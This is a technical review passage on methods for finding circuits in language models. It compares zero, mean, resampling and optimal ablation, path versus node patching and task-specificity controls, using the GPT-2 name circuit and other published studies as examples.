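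The bias task is a partial exception. It included only prompts on which Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped wrong answer, but small circuits often favored the correct one, especially when they distinguished positions. A measure based on the difference between the two answers therefore fell at first and recovered only as the circuits grew.

### What the schemas assume

A schema makes circuits depend on someone's judgment about which tokens correspond across prompts. Every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, so the researchers had to analyze sentences that begin with "Mary and John" separately from those that begin with "John and Mary". A single schema could cover both only by putting the two names in one span, which would mix signals that the circuit has to keep separate.

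In the automated version, a language model makes this judgment. In the runs used for the main results, Claude's division of the prompts followed the formal rules in 92.4% to 100% of cases, but those were the best of three runs, and the lowest figure in any run was 48.1%. A person applying the same schemas agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the span assignments. The researchers discarded prompts whose division broke the rules but kept those with wrong labels, because they had no general way to detect them automatically. The spans also depend on the mask, because a token may never get its own span if the gradient underestimates its importance.

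There is no gold standard for choosing among schemas. If a schema produces a more faithful circuit, that is some evidence for it, but spans chosen for high faithfulness may not match the units the model uses. Distinguishing positions also does not settle which edges belong in the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared PEAP with ACDC on ten pairs of prompts. On one of the paper's two overlap scores, the PEAP and ACDC circuits for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.03, compared with 0.31 for PEAP and a closely related gradient method.

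Ignoring positions has drawbacks too. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but the circuit uses only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and position. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extended this circuit by searching over 25 hand-written position rules and all 144 heads. With 63 added combinations of head and position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's wrong answers, up from 14.2%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Hand-written position rules can evidently capture much of the model's behavior when the sentences are this regular.

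### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have corrupted only the position signal in a trained language model, rerun circuit discovery and compared the resulting circuits. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped position vectors but measured attention and logits. Wang and colleagues reversed the position information in one group of heads and measured the logit difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) swaps the keys of two tokens while holding their values fixed, but keys contain information about content as well as position.

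Ordinary corrupted prompts also mix identity and position. Zhang and Nanda note that when "Mary" replaces the second "John" in the Mary sentence, patching may trace either the identity of the original answer or its position.

In GPT-2, one could run the Mary sentence with its tokens unchanged but its position vectors shuffled, then use activations from that run as the patches in a standard discovery method. The method would find the edges that carry the position signal. If many of these edges also appeared in a circuit found with all-position averages but not in one found with position-specific averages, much of the first circuit's size would be due to lost position information. The test would miss some of the signal, because the set of tokens each position can attend to can also give GPT-2 information about order.

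## How the replacement value and the scope of a patch change the circuit

A researcher running an ablation chooses what replaces a component's output and how much of the rest of the model may respond, as well as whether to average at each position or over all of them. Each choice changes what happens to shared state, and therefore which components appear to belong to the circuit.

### An average and a deviation

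Let *z*(*x*) be a component's output on input *x*, and let μ be its average over some set of inputs. The output is then the average plus a deviation:

*z*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*)

The average μ holds what the component writes on every input, such as a spike at the first token or a signal that a name comes next. The deviation δ(*x*) holds what is specific to *x*, such as that the name is Mary.

The table shows how each kind of ablation affects the two parts. *V* is the average squared length of the deviation, *x*′ is an unrelated input, and *a*\* is the learned constant of optimal ablation.

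| Ablation | Replacement | Change in the output | Average squared length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −μ − δ(*x*) | ‖μ‖² + *V* |
| Mean | μ | −δ(*x*) | *V* |
| Resample | μ + δ(*x*′) | δ(*x*′) − δ(*x*) | 2*V* |
| Optimal | *a*\* | *a*\* − μ − δ(*x*) | ‖*a*\* − μ‖² + *V* |

If a component's mean output μ has length 10 and its total variance *V* around that mean is 9, the average squared change is 109 for zero ablation, 9 for mean ablation and 18 for resampling. Zero ablation therefore disturbs the model most when a component writes nearly the same thing every time, as components that write spikes and position signals do. Mean ablation keeps these constants if the researcher averages separately at each position. Resampling also keeps them, but it inserts information about another input, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

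The average depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues average over templates, which preserves the signal that a name comes next. An average over general text would keep a first-token spike but lose most of that signal.

If a component matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, its effect came from its average output. That average is the same on every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model treats one prompt differently from another. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a single attention head seemed to drive one feature under zero ablation, but that circuit disappeared under mean ablation. The post covers one layer and synthetic text, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

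Some researchers add random noise to the word embeddings instead of replacing a component's output. Zhang and Nanda compared noise of three times the embeddings' standard deviation with swapping one name for another. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, swapping names detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while noise detected no Name Mover Heads and two S-Inhibition Heads. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps by signalling that a name is repeated, look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur on real text. Noise this large would also account for most of the stream's length at the noised word, so normalization would shrink the position signal there, although they did not measure this.

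### The constant that does least harm

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. By this definition, most of the damage an ablation does by disturbing shared state would be spoofing.

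Their method replaces the component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

*a*\* = argmin*ₐ* E[*D*(*M*(*x*; *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on *x*, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, *D* is the loss, and E averages over the task's inputs. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson use the KL divergence as the loss, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. No formula gives *a*\*, so they start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

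The argument for the method is that zeros, averages, resampled outputs and learned constants are all independent of the current input, so they all delete the same information about it. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss with the output fixed at *a*. Zero ablation has a loss of *g*(0), mean ablation has a loss of *g*(μ), and resampling has the average of *g* over the values it draws. None of these can be lower than the minimum, *g*(*a*\*), and any loss above it must therefore come from spoofing.

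On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median head or MLP block with the learned constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, at least two-thirds of the damage measured with the older methods was an effect of the replacement.

The choice of replacement value also changes how good a circuit looks. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits found with learned constants had 88% lower loss than the best found with resampling, 62% lower than with averages and 32% lower than with outputs from a matched prompt with different names. Li and Janson also compared automatically found circuits with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other methods, automatic circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit had 84% to 85% lower loss, but with learned constants, the best circuit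 of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

Li and Janson take this as a sign that the manual circuit was close to optimal and that spoofing had inflated its loss. But the constants outside a circuit are trained together for that particular circuit, so they may also make up for parts it lacks. That would also narrow the gap between a good circuit and a poor one, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

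Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a learned constant, which can supply anything the task requires on every input, such as a spike or the signal that a name comes next. A component that writes only a constant will therefore score zero, even if the model fails without it. This is useful for excluding shared state from a circuit, but it also leaves out components that the behaviour requires.

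### What two matched prompts have in common

Patching between matched prompts has a similar blind spot. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer mean ablation. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 tasks, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average over the training data.

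In one task, the code creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between ".add" and "+=". For a version where the variable is always called "current", Gao and colleagues describe a two-step circuit. One head copies the name "current" to the token where the code creates the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it.

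In the general version, the variable's name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair. The part of the circuit that copies the name therefore has the same output for both prompts, so δ(*x*′) − δ(*x*) is zero and patching changes nothing. The test would miss this step, even though the model needs it to find the type. Mean ablation detects the step because it removes the name.

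The Mary-and-John task has the same problem. Zhang and Nanda made their corrupted prompts by changing only the second "John" to "Mary". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so everything the model computes at positions before that word is identical in both prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes two heads that act just after the first "John". Patching them at that position cannot change the output, however much the output depends on them.

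Spikes, attention sinks and position signals are also usually the same in both prompts. Matched patching therefore preserves them, which makes it a good way to avoid attributing the effects of a model-wide disturbance to a single component. But it also assigns almost no importance to the MLP block that writes the spike in LLaMA2-7B, even though the model collapses without that spike.

The example shows that matched patching can miss a necessary part, but Gao and colleagues give little evidence of how often it does. They mention only that, in early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to reach and gave circuits they found unsatisfying. They also concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, in which the model's behavior must hold up when any component outside the explanation takes values from arbitrary other inputs. Causal scrubbing was much harder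 for their early circuits to pass.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual internal states should harm performance far more often than help it, so a good score is unlikely to be luck. However, their pruning method searches for the components that score best with every other component set to its average, and such a search would favour any rare case in which the unusual state helps. They reduce this worry by showing that ablating only the circuit severely damages performance on the task.

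Their evaluation also fits a scale and a shift to the pruned model's logits, because pruned models were often poorly calibrated. This correction would hide a uniform rescaling of the logits from a change in the final normalization scale. That helps in finding the parts that choose between ".add" and "+=", but a good score is not evidence that the circuit reproduces the model's confidence.

### The name circuit under two kinds of patch

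The scope of a patch matters as much as the replacement value. A good example is the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before |
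| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Give a similar signal, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word | Copy the name when the main heads are missing |
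| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Suppose a researcher wants to know how head 8.6 influences head 10.0. Node patching, the ordinary form of activation patching, replaces the output of head 8.6 for every later component. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues do it, sends the change only to a chosen input of head 10.0, in this case its query.

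| Part of the model | Node patching | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in layer 9 | Recompute | Keep their recorded outputs |
| MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 | Recompute | Recompute |
| Normalization scale at the input to head 10.0 | Changes for query, key and value | Changes for the query only |
| Attention pattern of head 10.0 | Responds to new queries and keys | Responds to the new query only |
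| Components after head 10.0 | Respond to every change before them | Respond only to the change in head 10.0 |

With node patching, the logit difference reflects everything in the second column, including backup heads and changes in scale throughout the later layers. Path patching excludes most of these effects, but the query still passes through a normalization whose scale can change. That change can sharpen or flatten the attention of head 10.0 regardless of what information head 8.6 was carrying about "John". Excluding this effect also requires freezing the scale.

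### Keeping the attention patterns

Pattern-preserving ablation keeps the attention weights fixed. The researcher runs the model normally and records every head's attention pattern, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads fixed to their recorded patterns. The later heads still copy from a changed residual stream, but with the same attention weights as before. If a head had 80% of its weight on a sink before the ablation, it keeps 80% there, so the ablation cannot shift that weight to other tokens.

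The procedure comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction that a longer context normally brings. Removing most other heads seemed to increase that improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that losing those heads harmed ordinary prediction and left more tokens for copying to help with, so a rise in the score need not involve the copying mechanism.

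Preserving the attention patterns hides any component that works by redirecting attention. An induction head finds the right token because an earlier head has stored, at each position, which token came before. The induction head reads this information through its keys, which affect only its attention pattern. If that pattern is fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token after the earlier head is deleted. In the Mary circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads would also be largely hidden, because they act on the queries of the Name Movers.

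This limits what we can conclude from a weak effect. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the method to study why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. They zeroed one head at a time, kept the original attention of all the others, and tested whether removing the specialized heads that form around that point improved the predictions. The results were mixed across models and texts, and they concluded that they could not attribute the decline to specific heads. Their test would have missed any harm a head caused by changing where other heads attend.

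### How far a circuit's score can move

These choices can change the verdict on a published circuit. Miller and colleagues identify six that a researcher has to make when testing one:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or individual neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- what value to use as the replacement;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at particular ones;
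- whether to damage a normal run or restore values in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. They then retested three circuits: the name circuit, one in a small attention-only model that completes a Python function's documentation, and one in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

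Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves in place many connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit as described favored the right name by a larger logit difference than the full model did. Recovery was lower when activations were replaced with resampled values rather than averages, and also when edges were ablated at every position.

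Two smaller details also affected the score. It rose as more prompts went into the averages used for ablation, possibly because an average over a few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names. It also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. A good average can therefore hide large errors in both directions. In the real data, individual prompts varied so widely that a few scored tens of thousands of percent.

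The other circuits were also sensitive to these choices. The documentation circuit scored much lower when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, and much higher again when they used averages instead of resampled values. For the sports circuit, switching from averages to resampled values reduced accuracy to zero. With only averages, a model has to guess among three sports and is right a third of the time. A resampled value comes from another athlete's prompt and pushes the model towards that athlete's sport. The original work aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a complete circuit, so the sports result does not refute it.

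### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

A faithful circuit should also make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by measuring how often a circuit chose the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

The table compares the manual circuit with a 6,498-edge circuit found using integrated gradients. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the circuit chose the wrong name, counting only prompts that the model got right by about as small a margin as it got others wrong.

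| Circuit | Replacement | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong | Wrong name on close calls the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Manual | Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% | 28.7% |
| Manual | Optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Gradient-based | Mean | 99.1% | 41.7% | 18.1% |
| Gradient-based | Resample | 97.8% | 51.4% | 26.6% |
| Gradient-based | Optimal | 99.8% | 44.0% | 7.7% |

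Most of the manual circuit's large apparent improvement at reproducing errors under resampling seems to be noise, judging by the last column. With resampled values, the circuit also chooses the wrong name far more often on close calls that the model got right. Within the matched prompts, it chose the wrong name more often when the model had done so too, by about 11 percentage points with resampling, 10 with averages and 9 with learned constants. The replacement value therefore had much more effect on how often the circuit made mistakes than on whether those mistakes matched the model's.

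The gradient-based circuit did better on this comparison, with differences of about 24 points for averages, 25 for resampling and 38 for learned constants. Learned constants evidently do not prevent a circuit from reproducing errors. They probably just removed noise from the manual circuit, which then nearly always chose the right name because it lacked the parts behind the model's errors.

No replacement value was consistently the most favourable in the documentation task. For the manual circuit, resampling reduced agreement on correct answers from 77.1% to 47.2% but hardly changed agreement on errors. For the gradient-based circuit, switching from averages to learned constants raised agreement on correct answers from 65.6% to 89.9% but lowered agreement on errors from 69.4% to 60.0%.

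The extended name circuit from the previous section gives more direct evidence that the original circuit was missing parts. Zhang and colleagues chose the added parts using averages as replacement values, but these parts also helped under resampling. Agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers, whereas added noise alone would not have improved both.

They then used path patching to find out how the additions worked on the 137 errors that the extended circuit newly reproduced. They took the change in the S-Inhibition Heads' input from the second "John" and passed it only to the queries of the Name Movers, leaving the keys and values unchanged. This alone made the original circuit produce the wrong name in 120 cases. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack",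 keeping the attention weights on it fixed, the right name returned in 107 cases. In 68 of these, the correction disappeared when they held the S-Inhibition outputs constant.

Pattern-preserving ablation could not have found this mechanism, because the mechanism changes where the Name Movers attend. The manual circuit omits it because averages over many sentences replaced the information about the particular object. Those averages kept the model in a fairly normal state but also removed a real influence on its answer.

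### Whether a correct circuit exists apart from the ablation

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for studying how the model picks between names, taking that decision as given.

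Their strongest evidence is the compiled transformer from the previous section, where zero ablation and resampling required different circuits because only resampling kept the position signal. Each circuit was right for its own purpose. The same argument applies to spikes and sinks, so whether the block that writes a spike belongs in the name circuit depends on whether the circuit is supposed to run without the rest of the model's constants.

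However, zero ablation is a poor way to pose even the first of those questions. It removes a component's average output, which takes away the signal that a name comes next but also changes the normalization scale and may remove a sink. Replacing the output with its average over general text, as Gao and colleagues do, removes most of what is specific to the task and keeps the constants that every task needs. This is better for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name but not the model's general machinery.

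Li and Janson regard the lowest achievable loss as the one proper measure of a component's importance, so they would reject the idea that all ablations are equally legitimate. Their proof gives a unique minimum, but only after someone has chosen the task's inputs and decided that supplying a constant doesn't count toward a component's importance. Someone who wants to know what the model needs to produce names at all has no reason to accept the second condition.

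Many of the differences that Miller and colleagues measured also do not reflect different purposes. Averaging over four prompts instead of 100, for example, gives a worse estimate for the same task. Testing an edge circuit by ablating heads is, as they say, a mismatch between the claim and the test. A circuit can therefore be wrong even relative to its own ablation.

Comparing ablations can also show what a component contributes. If replacing its output with zeros has an effect but replacing it with an average does not, the component probably supplies a constant. If the effect appears with an average over general text but not with the output from a matched prompt, the component probably carries something that the original and matched prompts share. If the effect disappears when attention patterns are held fixed, the component probably acts by changing where later heads attend. Each interpretation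 requires checking the normalization scale, because changing the replacement value usually changes the scale too.

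## Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

Another way to detect shared state is to run the same ablation on other tasks. If a component matters to the Mary sentence because it maintains an attention sink or keeps the normalization scale in its usual range, ablating it should also harm arithmetic, translation and most other tasks. If the component only helps to pick out names, ablating it should not harm arithmetic.

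### Two comparisons

Li and Subramani turned this idea into a measurement. Let Δ(*A*, *B*) be the drop in accuracy on task *A* after ablating the circuit for task *B*. With *n* tasks, the specificity gap for *A* is

gap(*A*) = Δ(*A*, *A*) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ Δ(*A*, *B*), summed over all *B* ≠ *A*

If ablating the name circuit lowers accuracy on names by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

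The gap is computed within a single task, so it never compares points on an easy task with points on a hard one. But one task's gap can mislead when ablating some circuits does more damage than ablating others, whatever the task. Suppose ablating the name circuit lowers the score by 60 points on both the name task and the addition task, and ablating the addition circuit lowers it by 20 points on both. The gap is then 40 for names and −40 for addition, although neither circuit is specific. The average gap over the two tasks is zero, as it should be when neither circuit is specific to its task.

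A size-matched random control answers a different question, namely whether the circuit matters more than any other set of parts of the same size. Li and Subramani draw the control from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, and calculate

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Comparing a circuit with a random set of components does not rule out shared state as a confounder, because ablating the few components that maintain that state would also do more damage than ablating a random set. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, a single MLP block writes the massive activations, and the model collapses without them. Deleting a random block would rarely do as much harm.

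### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani studied two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. They scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit was the set of units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of those prompts. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

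They did this with two kinds of unit (heads and whole MLP blocks, or individual MLP neurons) and two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients). The last column of the table shows the median share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers.

| Units | Method | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages | Share of a prompt's circuit covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
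| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |

When the units were heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks also had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, meaning that 56% of the units in at least one of the two circuits were in both. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

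Neuron circuits were far more specific, but they covered under 5% of what the method scored as important on a typical prompt. With such low coverage, a task circuit can leave out the components that determine the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the study in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into a larger set of rarely active signals. Ablating the 256 features shared across name prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that those that select the name vary by prompt.

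### How much the ablation removes

The near-zero gaps are less informative than they look, because these component circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt contains between 20 and 24 of the 26 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition contains all 28. A model without most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks. If ablating any of the circuits reduces accuracy to chance, the gap is zero regardless of what the circuits do in the intact model.

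The random control has the same weakness. RelP's component circuits had an average necessity of only 0.11, so ablating random components of the same types did nearly as much damage as ablating the circuit. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits leave too few MLP blocks outside the circuit to build a control of the same composition.

Ablating a neuron circuit removes much less of the model than ablating a component circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG neuron circuit has 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or about 0.9%. Comparing components with neurons therefore confounds the size of the units with the amount of the model deleted. The amount seems to matter, since the neuron gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each prompt instead of the top 10%.

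Smaller component circuits show some signs of specificity. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Li and Subramani also took the components that appeared on every prompt of a task and ablated only those missing from another task's circuit. For addition, this removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating these components harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more, so circuit size does not fully explain the lack of specificity.

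### Auditing single heads

Removing one head at a time avoids most of this damage, provided that the code sets the head's output to zero before the layer mixes the heads together. In GPT-2 small, each head's output is 64 numbers.

As the opening section described, Huang found code that zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing, and its scores were almost unrelated to the correct ones (*r* = 0.057). The same mismatch appeared in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with the same design (*r* = 0.001). The mistake is easy to make because the program runs normally and produces plausible rankings. Huang therefore wrote tests to check that an ablation changes exactly one head's output before the mixing.

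In Huang's copying task, the prompt gives four random words and repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. With the correct ablation, the five selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats on fresh prompts, compared with 0.029 for random heads and an average of 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws from either control had as large an effect as the selected heads, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

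The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Ablating them lowered log-probability on copying by 0.139 nats more than on simple addition, compared with 0.011 for random heads (*p* = 0.078). The implied drop on addition is about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying. In the larger run, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274).

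These results do not prove specificity, but they do not show that the heads are generic either. GPT-2 small answered none of the addition problems correctly, so the control task measures small changes in the probability of answers the model did not give. An unrelated task that the model can do would be a better test. Still, the procedure can detect specificity, since the selected heads in DistilGPT2 passed the same comparison (0.492 nats against 0.023, *p* = 0.001).

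### Choosing a fair random set

Choosing random control heads from the same layer can make the comparison too strict. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested OLMo 1B on sequences such as days and months, where the model has to supply the next item. The five heads that best fitted the expected attention pattern were all in layer 0, the first layer, and ablating them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating five random heads from that layer also reduced accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. If later layers depend on nearly everything the first layer writes, a head there may do something specific even though ablating it does little more damage than ablating others in the layer. Choosing random heads from the whole model would make the comparison too lenient, because almost any first-layer head would look special.

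The control is much more useful in later layers. On the task of completing a range of years, ablating five heads spread over layers 4 to 11 of Pythia 1B lowered performance by 69 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

The number of random sets drawn also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They forced random sets of 100 heads from matching layers to attend to one region, and the effect on the answer ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across sets. A study that drew only one set could have found an effect in either direction.

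Kadir and Sonntag also built sets of heads meant to cause general damage, including attention-sink heads, whole layers, and random sets of up to 400 heads. They blocked each set's attention to the image and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. Each set's score was the drop when the image showed the answer minus the drop when it did not. One set of 100 selected heads scored 0.126, while the damage sets scored at most 0.025. Blocking the damage sets' attention to text instead lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.23 to 0.78 on a question that needed no image, so these heads do affect the model's answers.

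Circuit studies could also use this control. For example, a researcher testing the Mary circuit could ablate known sink heads, or the block that writes a massive activation, and check whether the specificity score stays near zero. If it doesn't, the score partly measures damage to shared state.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

Comparing the selected heads with a random set also favors the selected heads, because they were chosen for having the largest measured effects, which are partly due to luck. Huang addresses this by testing on separate prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use a stronger check, repeating the entire search on data with the signal removed.

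Pythia-410M received prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and had to choose between two words. Neither word was correct, but the model's preference shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. To find the attention heads behind this shift, the method shortlists 192 of the model's 384 heads by their direct contribution, narrows these to 48 by intervening on each, and then builds a set of up to 12, adding one head at a time. It favors sets for which ablating the heads removes the shift and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the other count reproduces it.

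To build the null distribution, Li and colleagues paired prompts with 50 Bs and prompts with 150, swapped the two labels in each pair with a probability of one half, and ran the search again from the beginning. After 99 repetitions, they calculated

*p* = (1 + *c*)/(99 + 1)

where *c* is the number of shuffled searches that scored at least as well as the real one. None did, so *p* was 0.01, the lowest value that 99 repetitions allow. They could run the test only for randomly ordered symbols. Each of their three fixed orderings had just one distinct prompt per count, which left too little to shuffle.

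This rules out luck in the search, but not all damage to shared state. An ablation that made the model unresponsive to everything would also remove the shift on the real labels, and the shuffled labels have almost no shift to remove. The replacement test guards better against such damage, because general damage should not push the model towards the high-count answer when replacing in one direction and towards the low-count answer when replacing in the other.

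For some comparisons, Li and colleagues also designed a control that replaces each selected head with one from the same layer whose output has a similar length. This control suits the normalization problem well because outputs of similar length tend to change the scale by similar amounts, although their directions matter too.

The next test of the heads used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed" and answered a yes-or-no question about which state had more support. It was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads selected only on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports.

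Li and colleagues count this harm to a second task as a success, since it suggests that the heads do something useful beyond the artificial prompts. In Li and Subramani's test, the same kind of result would count against the circuit. Both readings are reasonable, because two tasks may share a computation. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shared computation could be weighing evidence or merely writing "yes" or "no".

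### Why circuits overlap

Li and Subramani found the same 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) in all six EAP-IG circuits of Llama-3.2-3B. These components illustrate the possible explanations.

One of the heads, L4H10, is an attention sink that puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. It might appear in every circuit because ablating it damages shared state, but being a sink head is not enough to show this. Xu tested models on prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that best matched the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and four of the five were mainly sink heads. When Xu excluded sink heads and chose again, ablation lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, as expected for a real circuit. In OLMo 1B, the same exclusion discarded heads needed for the task, and ablating the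 remaining candidates had almost no effect.

The check with averages suggests that lost constants are not the main reason component circuits show low specificity. Li and Subramani averaged each component's output at each token position over corrupted prompts from the task being tested, which should preserve most of a first-token spike and a constant position signal. The component gaps still rose by only about one point, while the neuron gaps rose by 4 to 7 points, so zero ablation may have understated the specificity of neuron circuits. However, averages do not preserve the normalization scale, and replacing most of a model's MLP blocks with constants would disable the model even if every sink and spike remained.

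Coarse units are a more likely explanation for the 14 MLP blocks. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and ablating the block removes everything they contribute to every task. Two tasks can depend on the same block without using the same information in it. The larger gaps for neurons support this explanation. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports it. In that paper, ablating groups of features for facts about countries usually left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%. Features for changing verb forms were less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy on other tasks to between 62% and 73% in the worst cases.

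Models may also reuse general computations across tasks. Head L15H18 in Llama-3.2-3B puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, much of it on task-relevant tokens, such as the digits in addition problems and the names in name prompts. Ablating this head could harm both tasks because both need a head to find those tokens. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse might help models generalize, which would make the shared components worth studying for their own sake.

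The best evidence for reuse comes from changing a circuit in a way that should improve it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares the name task in GPT-2 Medium with a task that asks for the color of one of three objects. The two circuits share 25 of 32 heads (78%). But on the color task, the heads that steer copying away from wrong answers spread their signal over all the colors. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the name circuit raised accuracy on the color task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

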